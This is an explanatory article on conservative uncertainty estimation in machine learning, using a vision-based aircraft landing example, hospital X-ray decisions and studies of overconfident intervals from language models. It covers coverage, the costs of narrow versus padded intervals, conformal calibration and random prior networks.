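# Conservative Uncertainty Estimation in Machine Learning: Choosing Intervals That Are Too Wide Over Intervals That Are Wrong

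## What an interval promises and what makes it conservative

In statistics and machine learning, conservative uncertainty estimation means attaching a margin of error to a prediction so that mistakes in the margin make it too wide rather than too narrow. The result is usually an interval, a range reported for an unknown value. When the unknown is a label, such as a diagnosis, the result is a prediction set, a list of labels that should include the right one. Engineers use such estimates when a person or machine will act on the range and a falsely narrow one would do harm. "Conservative" has several meanings in this literature, and an estimate can satisfy one while failing another.

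An aircraft can use a camera to find its position during landing. A neural network picks out the corners and edges of the runway in each image, and a geometric solver uses those points to calculate the aircraft's position and orientation. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) lists mislabelled corners, a misidentified runway edge and lighting artefacts as ways this can fail without any obvious sign. Satellite navigation already has a routine for handling such hidden errors. With each position, the receiver computes a protection level, which is a bound on the position error, and compares it with an alert limit, the largest error the manoeuvre can tolerate. The chance of an undetected error beyond the limit must stay below a fixed figure called the integrity risk.

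Suppose the network estimates from the camera image that the aircraft is 2 m to the right of the runway's centreline, and the alert limit is 10 m. With an interval of ±1 m, the approach continues. If the network has mistaken a taxiway line for the runway edge and the aircraft is really 13 m off, the crew has no reason to doubt the reported numbers. If the interval is ±12 m instead, the bound exceeds the alert limit and the aircraft goes around, even if it was actually over the centreline.

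An interval that is too narrow does damage even if no pilot sees it. As *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) explains, a landing system combines the camera's position with other sensors in a navigation filter, which needs a calibrated error estimate for every reading because it weights readings by the inverse of their stated variance. A camera with a stated standard deviation of 1 m, combined with another sensor at 3 m, gets nine tenths of the weight. If the camera's real standard deviation is 5 m, it should get about a quarter. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) uses the same stated uncertainties to detect and reject faulty outputs in flight.

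### Ten approaches to a runway

The table gives invented figures for ten approaches: the camera's estimate of the sideways offset in metres (positive to the right), the true offset, and three candidate intervals centred on the estimate.

| Approach | Estimate | True offset | Error | ±1 m | ±2 m | ±6 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | in | in | in |
| 2 | −1.2 | −0.9 | 0.3 | in | in | in |
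| 3 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 1.6 | miss | in | in |
| 4 | 0.0 | −0.7 | −0.7 | in | in | in |
| 5 | −0.8 | −2.6 | −1.8 | miss | in | in |
| 6 | 1.5 | 1.3 | −0.2 | in | in | in |
| 7 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 1.2 | miss | in | in |
| 8 | −2.4 | −1.5 | 0.9 | in | in | in |
| 9 | 0.7 | 5.5 | 4.8 | miss | miss | in |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.7 | −0.4 | in | in | in |

Suppose the designers state that their interval will contain the true offset in 90% of approaches. This 90% is the nominal level, written 1 − α, so here α = 0.1. A miss is a case where the true value lies outside the interval, and coverage is the share of cases where it lies inside. On this table, coverage is 60% for the ±1 m interval, 90% for the ±2 m interval and 100% for the ±6 m interval. An interval is valid if its coverage is at least the nominal level, so the ±2 m and ±6 m intervals are valid and the ±1 m interval is not.

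The two remaining intervals differ in tightness. The narrowest symmetric interval that still catches nine of the ten offsets is ±1.8 m, or 3.6 m from end to end. The ±6 m interval is 12 m from end to end, so it has 8.4 m of excess width, which could be removed without making it invalid. An engineer who stretches ±2 m to ±6 m "to be safe" and still labels it 90% has padded the interval, and users of the system can no longer tell its real level.

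Ten cases are far too few to settle any of this. Coverage belongs to the method over the long run, and a method with true coverage of only 75% would still catch nine or more offsets out of ten about a quarter of the time. The formal definitions in Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2021), in *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems*, therefore refer to a probability distribution over all cases. If Γ(x) is the interval for input x, and y the true value, coverage is the probability that y lies in Γ(x), and validity requires

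P(y ∈ Γ(x)) ≥ 1 − α.

They measure tightness as the average distance between the interval's two ends. They need this measure because a model can achieve validity trivially by always returning the entire range of possible values. *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (2026) reports a case close to this, with intervals for the gap between groups in 100 test cohorts. Ninety-eight of the gaps fell inside their intervals, but the intervals were about 0.94 wide, so large relative to the gaps that they gave almost no indication of whether a gap was near zero.

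### Noise and ignorance

Some of the camera's error would remain however long its makers trained it, because haze and sensor noise blur the runway's corners by an amount that varies between frames. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. It comes from noise in the outcome itself, so more data cannot reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. For example, a network trained on dry asphalt has learned little about snow-covered runways, and training it on a few thousand pictures of snow would help.

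An interval has to allow for both noise in the data and the model's own error, but common recipes leave one out. A popular recipe trains an ensemble of several networks that differ in their random starting weights or training data. The simplest ensemble interval that Dewolf and colleagues describe is the mean prediction plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation of the networks' predictions, about 1.65 for a nominal 90% interval. This formula includes only the disagreement between networks and omits the noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 m, the model's own error has a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and the ensemble measures the model's error perfectly, the interval is ±0.82 m when it should be ±1.84 m. Its coverage is then about 54% instead of 90%.

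### Conservative compared with what?

An estimate is conservative if its stated uncertainty is never less than some reference. The term has no meaning without a specified reference, and authors in this field use at least three.

In one sense, an interval is conservative if its true coverage is at or above the nominal level. Dewolf and colleagues call such intervals "conservatively valid". Aviation engineers ask for more. *Learning Context-conditioned Gaussian Overbounds for Convolution-Based Uncertainty Propagation* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses overbounds, which are simple distributions, often Gaussian, whose tails are at least as heavy as those of the true error distribution. Intervals taken from an overbound are valid at every nominal level, whereas an ordinary valid interval only has to be valid at one.

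An estimate can also be conservative relative to the posterior of a stated Bayesian model, meaning that it is never narrower than that posterior. The model consists of a prior, which is a distribution over the unknown before any data arrive, and a likelihood, which gives the probability of the data for each possible value of the unknown. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior. This sense of "conservative" applies to methods built on random prior functions, which are untrained networks that a second network learns to imitate. Because the comparison is with a calculation, anyone can in principle check it without observing any outcomes, but it gives no assurance about outcomes unless the model is right.

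The third is the worst case in a set of distributions. Suppose the camera's error is Gaussian, with a standard deviation between 1 m and 3 m depending on the weather. An interval of ±5.9 m has coverage of at least 95% for every distribution in that set. On a clear day it will hardly ever miss. In a fog that pushes the standard deviation to 4 m, outside the set, its coverage drops to about 86%.

The gap between the Bayesian reference and true coverage is the most misleading. Suppose the landing system averages 100 camera readings, and its Bayesian model starts from a flat prior and treats the readings as independent, each with a standard deviation of 1 m. The posterior standard deviation is then 0.1 m, and the 95% interval is about ±0.2 m. A cautious engineer doubles it to ±0.39 m, which is conservative relative to the posterior. But cameras sit slightly crooked in their mounts, which shifts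 all the readings on one aircraft by the same amount, and this shift has a standard deviation of 0.5 m across the fleet. The doubled interval therefore covers the true position only about 56% of the time. With 10,000 readings, the doubled interval shrinks to ±0.04 m and its coverage falls to about 6%, because more readings narrow the posterior but don't reduce the shared shift.

*Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) compares Bayesian models of how many hard drives of each type fail. One of them has no term for shocks to the failure rate. Its 95% intervals represented its own predictive uncertainty, but they covered only 44% of outcomes on the 169 combinations of drive model and year with plentiful data. Intervals from the models that included shocks covered 94 to 97%. On drive models with sparse data, every variant's intervals covered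 95 to 99%, so a check limited to those drives would not have revealed the problem. Dewolf and colleagues similarly warn that intervals from Gaussian processes, a standard Bayesian tool for regression, will generally be invalid if the assumptions of normality and the chosen covariance function fit the data badly.

### Why trained models come out too narrow

Without correction, trained models tend to produce intervals that are too narrow, partly because of how they are trained. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2024) point out that a classifier's probability scores come from a process that optimises for accurate outputs, so a prediction scored at 99.9% is not necessarily more likely to be right than one scored at 95%. They concede in a note that the usual training loss does discourage confident mistakes to some extent. Liu and colleagues observe that methods fitted by likelihood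 optimisation improve average performance but do not guarantee that extreme errors won't be underestimated.

A model that fits well on average can still understate the chance of large errors. Suppose the camera's error has a standard deviation of 1 m in 99% of frames and 10 m in the remaining 1%. The best-fitting single Gaussian has a standard deviation of 1.41 m. Its 90% interval is too wide, covering about 97% of errors. Yet under this Gaussian, the chance of an error beyond 5 m is one in 2,500, when the real figure is one in 160. A designer who checked only the 90% interval would conclude that the model was conservative.

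The members of an ensemble can all give the same wrong answer if they learn from the same images and inherit the same labelling errors, and Rudner and Toner note that their agreement creates a false impression of confidence. If the errors of five networks have a correlation of 0.8 with one another, the spread between the networks is less than half the typical error of their average. Adding networks does not help, because the error they share never appears in the spread.

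Another problem is distribution shift, where the inputs in use differ from those in training. Rudner and Toner's example is a self-driving car trained in San Francisco and sent to Boston in winter. Good average coverage can hide the effect. *Reconstructing Missing Mandi Prices in North-East India with Regional Factors* (2026) estimates unreported prices at Indian wholesale markets. In the state of Assam, its nominal 80% intervals contained 79.5% of the prices held out for testing. In Meghalaya and Manipur, coverage was 65 to 67% for weeks that were at least nine weeks from any actual report. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) describes a similar pattern in an established Bayesian model of birth rates. The model's 80% intervals were close to target overall, but coverage was about 63% in the last five years of the forecast for populations that started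 from moderately low fertility.

Sometimes intervals are too narrow because of a shortcut in the model's design. The forecasting model in *TinyCast* (2026) produces a long forecast in blocks and computes each block from the median of the previous one, as though that median were known. As a result, the intervals don't widen as uncertainty accumulates, and the nominal 80% intervals captured 68.0% of outcomes.

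### How large the shortfall is

The shortfall is easy to measure in language models, because anyone can ask one for an interval and compare it with a known answer. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, 400 questions about population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. Each question called for an estimate with a 95% interval. Coverage ranged from 9% to 44%. Larger models did better (42.6% for Claude Opus against 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku). More reasoning effort widened the intervals but did not improve their calibration.

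Conformal calibration, which sets the width from held-out examples with known answers, brought coverage close to 95% in most cases. Hobor and colleagues describe the correction as a two- to fivefold expansion, but their formula applies that factor to the full original width on each side of the estimate, so the corrected interval is four to ten times as wide as the model's. The raw figures call for some caution because models that declined hard questions answered an easier set, and at least one prompt used the term "confidence interval", which might be read as the sampling error of a survey.

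In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini on order-of-magnitude puzzles, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Its intervals covered 63% of answers at a nominal 90%, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%, so raising the level in the prompt barely changed coverage. They propose that a model works from only part of its own distribution, with the tails cut off. If that part holds a share β of the probability, coverage at a nominal level of 1 − α is β(1 − α), which can never exceed β. This is an assumption that fits the plateau, but a model that gives much the same range at every level would also fit.

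Those are small models from 2024 and 2025, but newer models have the same problem. In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) asked twelve AI agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, to estimate causal effects from data files. On both of the study's exams, the nominal 95% intervals contained the truth less than 95% of the time. In about three quarters of the misses, the interval was centred near the truth but was too narrow to include it.

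Widening intervals does not fix undercoverage if the extra width goes to the wrong cases. In *Predictive Credit*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had a DeepSeek model forecast the effect of changes to machine-learning pipelines. Its nominal 80% intervals covered 51.4% of outcomes. When the model also received a written explanation of the change, its intervals were 21% wider but covered 49.3%.

Models are not always overconfident, however. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) asked six models, without web access, to predict the results of economic experiments that became public only after each model's reported knowledge cut-off. For five of the models, 80% intervals covered between 74.7% and 82.9% of results, statistically indistinguishable from the target. Only the oldest, GPT-5.1, fell clearly short, at 65.3%. Intervals also tended to be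 wider where errors were larger, as they should be. Vivalt's prompts told the models to allow for both uncertainty about the effect and sampling noise in the published estimate, which may explain some of the difference from the other studies. The choice of an 80% level may explain more, because it leaves the tails untested. In the Assam price data, the 80% intervals were almost exactly right but the 95% intervals covered only 90.7%, and a landing system needs a level far higher than 80% or 95%.

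## Why a miss can cost more than extra width

The coverage level an interval needs depends on how harmful a miss is compared with extra width. The simplest way to find that level is to assign a loss to each and choose the interval with the lowest expected total loss.

Suppose the landing camera's error is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and the system reports its estimate plus or minus w. Every metre of the interval, measured from end to end, costs c in needless go-arounds, fuel and delay. Every miss costs C, however large it is (the interval score, a common way of grading intervals, charges more the further outside the truth lies). The expected cost of one report is then

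2cw + C·P(|error| > w).

Increasing w adds to the first term at a rate of 2c. It also takes in a thin slice of probability at each end of the interval, which lowers the second term at a rate of 2C·φ(w/σ)/σ, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. Widening pays for as long as the saving exceeds the price, so the best half-width satisfies

φ(w/σ) = cσ/C.

With σ = 1 m, c = 1 and C = 100, the height of the curve has to be 0.01, which it reaches at w = 2.72 m. That interval has 99.3% coverage. The table gives its expected cost and the expected cost of intervals with the wrong width.

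| Interval | Half-width (m) | Cost of width | Cost of misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interval | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 30% too narrow | 1.90 | 3.80 | 5.73 | 9.5 |
| Best | 2.72 | 5.43 | 0.66 | 6.1 |
| 30% too wide | 3.53 | 7.06 | 0.04 | 7.1 |
| Double the best | 5.43 | 10.86 | 0.00 | 10.9 |

An interval that is 30% too narrow raises the total penalty by 3.4, while one that is 30% too wide raises it by only 1.0. The penalty for width grows linearly, but the penalty for misses grows faster and faster as the ends of the interval move in toward the peak of the bell curve.

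Uncertainty about the standard deviation σ has a similar effect. Suppose σ is either 0.5 m or 1.5 m, with equal probability. An engineer who knew σ would use a half-width of 1.48 m or 3.84 m, which average 2.66 m. An engineer who doesn't know σ should use 3.41 m, because nearly all the misses come from the case where σ is large. Staying at 2.72 m would give an average loss of 8.9, compared with 8.0 for the wider interval.

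Usually, the engineer estimates σ from a few test flights. If the camera has no bias and the engineer starts from the standard uninformative prior, the predicted error follows Student's t distribution, which looks like a Gaussian with heavier tails. For an estimated standard deviation of 1 m, the best half-width is 3.44 m after five test errors and 3.08 m after ten, and it falls towards 2.72 m with more tests. The extra width is justified because the engineer is uncertain about σ.

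All of this depends on the penalty for width being small. If it rises from 1 to 30 per metre, as might happen if a warehouse had to stock enough for the whole range of a demand forecast, the best half-width drops to 0.76 m, with a total penalty of 90.3. Reporting no interval gives a penalty of 100, while doubling the best width gives 103.7, so it is now better to err on the narrow side. Doubt about σ now narrows the best interval instead of widening it. With the same two possible values, 0.5 m and 1.5 m, the best half-width is 0.63 m. At a penalty of 40 per metre, the best interval has no width, because cσ/C is then 0.4, which is above the bell curve's maximum of 0.399.

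With Gaussian errors, making an interval slightly too wide is better than making it too narrow by the same amount only when the best coverage is above 68%. At 68%, the best half-width is σ, where the bell curve changes from bending downwards to bending upwards, and the penalty for a miss is about 4.1 times the penalty for a length σ of interval. Landing an aircraft calls for coverage well above 68%, so it is better to err wide there.

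### When the cheapest interval is a single point

Statisticians have long used loss functions that add a penalty for an interval's width to a penalty for missing the true value. *Decision Approach and Empirical Bayes FCR-Controlling Interval for Mixed Prior Model* (2009) credits Faith with introducing this kind of loss function in 1976. It has an awkward consequence when the penalties stay at c = 1 and C = 100 while the camera gets worse.

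| σ (m) | Best half-width (m) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 99.95% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 16.6 | 90.4% |
| 24.2 | 24.2 | 68% |
| 30 | 22.7 | 55% |
| 40 | 0 | 0% |

Past a certain point, a noisier camera gets a narrower interval, and the noisiest camera reports a single number with no interval, even though its user most needs a warning. *A Paradox in Decision-Theoretic Interval Estimation* (Casella, Hwang and Robert, 1993) examined this behaviour for Student's t, the case where σ is unknown. According to *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025), a method that cuts the interval to zero length whenever the sample's standard deviation is large enough can beat the usual t interval by this measure.

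The paradox arises because the penalty for width can grow without limit, while the penalty for a miss never exceeds C. Casella and colleagues avoid it by replacing the linear width penalty with a suitable nonlinear one. Limiting the width penalty also seems realistic for the aircraft, since a go-around carries the same penalty whether the bound was 12 m or 50 m.

Kabaila (2012), in *Note on a paradox in decision-theoretic interval estimation*, shows that dividing the length by σ also removes the paradox and gives back the usual t interval. He nonetheless advises against using this as a general method, because he thinks expected length and coverage are too different to combine in a single sum. He would instead set a minimum coverage and then minimize the interval's expected length. Casella and Hwang (1991), in *Evaluating Confidence Sets Using Loss Functions*, had made the related point that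 no single well-defined loss function accounts for both volume and coverage.

It seems sensible to choose a nominal coverage level based on the penalties for misses and extra width, and to keep that level fixed when the noise changes. That level doesn't determine how coverage is distributed across cases. In the estimation problem of *Revisiting the Lost Submarine Problem* (2026), coverage can vary with the data as long as it averages to the stated level, and the choice between the possible intervals depends on the loss function.

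### Acting on a guarantee

Some decision makers care less about the average result than about a floor under nearly all results. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, work out what such an agent needs to know. The agent sees an input x, chooses an action a(x) and receives a utility u(a, y) that also depends on the true label y. Along with the action, the agent states a utility certificate ν(x), which is a promised minimum. The promise must hold in a share 1 − α of cases:

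P(u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

The aim is to maximize the average certificate. For one input with known probabilities, the highest certifiable floor on an action's utility is a quantile of that utility, called value at risk in finance.

Their main example is a hospital that treats patients on the strength of a chest X-ray. They drew up these utilities with some help from AI:

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
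|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

Suppose a patient has a 90% chance of being normal and a 10% chance of having COVID-19. If α is 0.05, the hospital can't disregard COVID-19, because its probability is above 5%. Taking no action then guarantees a utility of only 0, while ordering more tests guarantees 4, the best available. If α is 0.15, the hospital can disregard COVID-19, and taking no action guarantees 10.

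The hospital could reach the same decisions without seeing any probabilities if it had the right prediction set. Under the max-min rule, it would find each action's lowest utility over the labels in the set, then choose the action for which that value is highest. For the set {normal, COVID-19}, the lowest utilities of the four actions are 0, 2, 2 and 4, so the hospital would choose "more tests". For the set {normal}, it would choose "no action".

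Kiyani and colleagues prove that choosing actions through prediction sets doesn't reduce the utility that can be certified. Any policy with a valid certificate defines, for each input, the set of labels for which its action would deliver at least the certified utility. The true label is in this set exactly when the action delivers that utility, so the set has the required coverage. Applying the max-min rule to the set then certifies at least as much utility as the original policy, because the rule can choose the original action. (Empty sets need a small fix.) Conversely, applying the max-min rule to any set with enough coverage yields a valid certificate. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) has the same result for a single observation, where value at risk equals the best worst-case utility over any set with enough coverage.

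They also show that, for α below 0.5, the max-min rule is optimal against the worst possible distribution for an agent who knows only the sets and their coverage. But the theorem that nothing is lost applies to sets built around the agent's utilities. A set built just to be small may waste its coverage on labels that don't matter to the decision.

Risk-Averse Calibration builds suitable sets from any model that outputs probabilities. For each patient, it uses the model to calculate the highest utility floor that any action could achieve at each level of coverage. It then divides coverage among patients, giving more to those whose floor drops little as coverage rises. A single number β controls this division, and the algorithm sets β on held-out patients with known diagnoses so that coverage reaches 1 − α. If the new patient is exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that reordering them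 would not change their joint distribution, the certificate holds with probability at least 1 − α even if the model is poor, although a poor model leads to low certificates.

The X-ray experiment compared Risk-Averse Calibration with choosing the action that has the highest expected utility under a calibrated model. That approach chose no action for more than 60% of COVID-19 patients. At α = 0.02, Risk-Averse Calibration reduced this to below 10% and lowered average utility by less than 5%. Its guaranteed utility was also higher than that of three other ways of building prediction sets at every α tested. In a second experiment, on film recommendations, recommending a film had a utility equal to its rating out of five minus three, and not recommending it had a utility of zero. At α = 0.05, the method cut recommendations of films rated 1 or 2 by 75% and average utility by 15%.

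The guarantee is an average over patients, so its failures can be concentrated in a small group. Imagine that 95% of patients are certainly normal and the other 5% are equally likely to have any of the four conditions. With α = 0.05, the hospital can promise every patient a utility of 10. It keeps that promise for all the normal patients and a quarter of the uncertain ones, or 96% of cases, so the certificate is valid. No other policy has a higher average certificate, yet the promise is worthless to the patients who most need care. Kiyani and colleagues accept that average guarantees may not be enough in practice, and say that their results extend to guarantees for groups chosen in advance.

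The argument also assumes that the action doesn't change the outcome being predicted. Whether a patient has pneumonia doesn't depend on what the doctor orders, but how well the patient recovers does. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) deals with outcomes that depend on the treatment, using a separate prediction set for each one. Good coverage for each treatment separately is not enough, because the decision maker picks the treatment whose set looks best, and a set may look good only because it is wrong. Suppose each of ten treatments independently has a 10% chance of getting a falsely optimistic set. A doctor who always chooses the treatment with the most optimistic set will be misled about 65% of the time. The paper proposes requiring coverage for the treatment that the sets lead the doctor to choose.

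### The agent who wants the best average

A risk-neutral agent, who wants the highest expected utility, needs a calibrated forecast instead, as Kiyani and colleagues explain when setting up their problem. A forecast is calibrated if, among all the cases where it gives the labels certain probabilities, the labels occur with those frequencies. In those cases, each action's expected utility is what the agent would calculate by treating the forecast as true. So no other way of turning forecasts into actions does better on average than choosing the action with the highest calculated utility.

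The two agents can disagree sharply about the same patient. If a patient has a 90% chance of being normal and a 10% chance of having COVID-19, taking no action has an expected utility of 9.0 and more tests only 4.4. When these are the only two possibilities, the risk-neutral hospital does nothing until the chance of COVID-19 passes 43%. The threshold is this high because, in the table, the utility of leaving a COVID-19 patient untreated is only 8 lower than that of testing them, and a needless test loses 6. If a hospital finds so many missed COVID-19 cases intolerable, the numbers in its table are probably wrong.

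Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, tested what happens when severe mistakes are priced much higher. They multiplied their cost by ten, which lowers the risk-neutral hospital's threshold from 43% to about 6%. Their objection to the max-min rule is that it ignores everything outside the set. The true label lies outside with a probability of up to α, and the loss there may be enormous. If the agent knows only the coverage, they show, the worst expected loss of an action is

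(worst loss inside the set) + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside),

where the second term counts only if it is positive.

Suppose α is 0.1 and the prediction set is {normal}. The max-min rule selects no action, since that loses nothing if the patient is normal. With the original losses, the corrected rule also selects no action. Taking no action could lose 10 if the true condition is outside the set, so its worst expected loss is 0.1 × 10 = 1, compared with 6 for more tests. If the losses from severe mistakes are ten times as large, the worst expected loss from taking no action rises to 0.1 × 100 = 10, and the corrected rule selects more tests.

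Their experiments on the same X-ray data showed this pattern too. With the original penalties, the two rules gave nearly identical results on ordinary prediction sets. With the higher penalties, Risk-Averse Calibration got much worse as α increased, while Wang and Dobriban's method stayed stable and almost eliminated critical mistakes. In a simplified driving task, Risk-Averse Calibration's losses began to rise once α passed about 0.03.

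Even with the higher penalties, the hospital that trusted its calibrated model did about as well on average loss as Wang and Dobriban's method. This suggests that setting the right penalty for dangerous errors can provide much of the caution a dangerous decision needs. The same is true of the landing camera, whose 99.3% coverage came from a risk-neutral calculation with a well-calibrated σ and a high penalty for misses. The set-based methods add a guarantee that holds even when the model is badly calibrated.

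### The case against padding

The strongest objections to deliberately wide margins come from the science of measurement. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the international guide to expressing measurement uncertainty from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), calls for realistic uncertainty values. An annex contrasts the guide's method with an older tradition in which a stated uncertainty had to be "safe", meaning never too small, and laboratories often made it large on purpose.

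JCGM argues that someone reporting a measurement usually can't tell whether it is safer to overstate or understate its uncertainty. Understating it leads people to trust the value too much, sometimes with disastrous results. But overstating it can lead them to buy more expensive instruments than they need, throw away costly products that were fine, or turn down a competent calibration laboratory.

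Padding also makes calculations that combine measurements less accurate. Suppose instrument A has a real standard deviation of 1 m, but its makers state 3 m to be safe, while instrument B has a correctly stated standard deviation of 2 m. A navigation filter that uses the stated figures gives B 69% of the weight. The combined estimate then has a standard deviation of 1.42 m, which is worse than using A alone. With the true figures, it would have been 0.89 m. A buyer comparing the two data sheets would also have picked the worse instrument. JCGM specifically warns against using a largest conceivable error in the formula for combining standard deviations, because the result has no clear meaning and is unusable in later calculations.

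Teams can also count the same caution twice. An engineer who knows that misses are harmful might double the camera's σ from 1 m to 2 m before passing it on. The landing system's designer then applies the cost formula with C = 100, which already accounts for that harm. The resulting half-width is 4.89 m, with a cost of 9.8 compared with 6.1 for the best interval. That is slightly worse than the interval that was 30% too narrow. If three teams in a row each add a margin of 50%, a well-calibrated ±3 m becomes ±10.1 m. This exceeds the 10 m alert limit, so every approach ends in a go-around.

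Padding hurts the risk-neutral hospital in the same way. If a forecaster raises a patient's 10% chance of COVID-19 to 50% to be safe, the hospital orders tests, and its average utility across all such patients falls from 9.0 to 4.4. Padding can also make decisions less cautious. In satellite tracking, assuming a wider position error can lower the calculated chance of a collision, an effect called probability dilution.

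### Putting the caution where others can see it

The usual reply to these objections is that caution is fine as long as it is built into a declared nominal level or the decision rule. JCGM allows a laboratory or user to multiply a realistic uncertainty by a factor to get an interval with a chosen level, provided they always state the factor so that anyone can divide it out. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* likewise warns against reporting intervals whose nominal level is unknown.

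Stating the interval's coverage level prevents most of the problems that extra width can cause. An engineer who reports "±2.72 m at 99.3%, Gaussian, σ = 1 m" gives the landing system the width it needs. A second user, for whom the penalty for a miss is 10 instead of 100, can use the reported σ to choose ±1.66 m, at about 90%. If the engineer had written "±2.72 m at 90%", the second user would have used the wrong width, and a navigation filter would have calculated a standard deviation of 1.65 m instead of 1 m.

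Stating a coverage level also lets others test the intervals. In *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via Decision-Theoretic Threshold Selection*, Wu, Lohmanova and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest prediction sets that meet a stated level of coverage with a stated degree of confidence. They deliberately gave a Bayesian model a bad prior on records of 442 diabetes patients, and its nominal 80% intervals covered only 49.2% of outcomes. Their method, which corrects the threshold on held-out patients, covered 80.0% with intervals 1.87 times as wide. On a breast cancer data set, the Bayesian sets were too large, covering 98.9% at a nominal 80%. Neither fault would have been visible without a stated level. A fixed safety factor would have helped in the first case but made the second worse.

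An interval's stated confidence level does not guarantee its actual coverage. In Epstein and colleagues' puzzles, GPT-4o-mini's coverage barely changed with the level requested. Asking a model like this for a higher level doesn't help until someone has calibrated its intervals.

Caution can also be built into the decision rule, but then it matters more that the prediction set accurately reflects the uncertainty. The max-min rule acts on the worst label in the set, so one label added for safety can change the decision. If someone pads {normal} to {normal, COVID-19}, the hospital sends the patient for tests and its guaranteed utility drops from 10 to 4. The rule must also fit the stakes, since Wang and Dobriban's results show that a rule that looks cautious can still fail to account for the most harmful outcomes.

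JCGM's claim that no direction of error is reliably safe is right for a laboratory that doesn't know who will use its results, but too strong for a landing system, whose designers know that a miss is far worse than a go-around. The designers may also know σ only roughly. By JCGM's figures, a standard deviation estimated from ten observations is itself uncertain by 24%. They can include that uncertainty in the error distribution, as with Student's t, and say that they have done so. This widens the interval while keeping its stated coverage accurate.

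A declared coverage level is harder to check when it is very high. With Gaussian errors and the penalties used above, the landing system's intervals should miss about 7 times in 1,000 approaches, and a test of a few thousand approaches would expose a serious shortfall. Confirming a requirement of one miss in ten million with 95% confidence would take about 30 million approaches without a miss. No one can fly that many, so the declared level depends on an assumption about the tails of the error distribution. A cautious engineer can assume heavier tails than the data suggest and state that assumption alongside the interval.

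## Training networks to imitate random functions

Epistemic uncertainty is the hardest part of a network's error to estimate, because it is largest on inputs unlike the training data. *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks* (Ciosek, Fortuin and colleagues, 2020) estimates it with two extra networks that never use the real labels. One has random weights and stays untrained. The other learns to match its outputs on the training inputs. The two networks agree closely on inputs similar to the training data and tend to differ elsewhere, so the size of the difference is a measure of uncertainty.

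For the landing camera, the procedure would be:

1. Create a network with random weights, the random prior function. Given a runway image, it outputs a number with no meaning.
2. Run it on every training image and record its outputs.
3. Train a second network, the predictor, to output the same number for the same image.
4. For each new image, run both networks and square the difference between their outputs.

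Suppose all the training images show dry runways. For an image of another dry runway, the random function outputs 0.45 and the predictor outputs 0.42, so the squared gap is 0.0009. For a snow-covered runway, the outputs are 1.30 and 0.40, so the squared gap is 0.81. This calculation doesn't use the network that estimates the aircraft's position, so engineers can add the random function and predictor to a finished system.

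Burda and colleagues had already used such a pair of networks in 2019, under the name random network distillation, to reward a reinforcement-learning agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. Others have since used the method to detect unfamiliar inputs and, in offline reinforcement learning, to penalise actions that the data don't cover. Ciosek and colleagues added a proof that the squared gap between the networks' outputs is conservative relative to a Bayesian posterior.

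Their full method trains B pairs, each with its own random function. Let m(x) be the average of the B squared gaps at input x, v(x) a measure of how much they vary between pairs, and e the average squared gap that remains on the training inputs. The estimated variance is

σ̂²(x) = max(0, m(x) + β·v(x) − e).

The engineer chooses β, and a higher value adds more variance where the pairs disagree. Subtracting e accounts for a predictor that has not fully learned its task. The result covers only epistemic uncertainty, so an interval for an actual outcome must also include the noise variance.

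### Why the expected gap is never too small

Let f be the random prior function, F its values on the training inputs, and h(x) the predictor's output at a new input x. Many functions that the prior could have produced take the values F on the training inputs. Their average at x is the posterior mean, μ(x), and their variance at x is the posterior variance. The gap splits into two parts:

f(x) − h(x) = [f(x) − μ(x)] + [μ(x) − h(x)].

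Now square both sides and average over all the functions that agree with F. The square of the first bracket averages to the posterior variance, by definition. The second bracket is the same for all these functions, because the predictor learned only from F and from random starting weights that have nothing to do with f. The cross term averages to zero because f(x) − μ(x) does. This leaves

expected squared gap = posterior variance + (μ(x) − h(x))².

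The last term can't be negative, so the expected squared gap is at least the posterior variance. The two are equal only if the predictor outputs exactly the posterior mean. Poor training or an unsuitable architecture increases the expected gap, which makes the estimate more cautious.

For most priors, the posterior variance depends on both the inputs and the values F. The random function's values are not the real labels, so the comparison holds only on average over F. Ciosek and colleagues call this property amortised conservatism, and it requires almost no assumptions about the prior.

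A stronger version, strict conservatism, holds when the prior is a Gaussian process, meaning that the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. The posterior variance then depends only on where the training inputs are, so it is the same for the random function's outputs as for the real labels. This is why the method doesn't need the labels. An untrained network becomes a Gaussian process only in the limit of infinite width, so strict conservatism holds only approximately for real networks.

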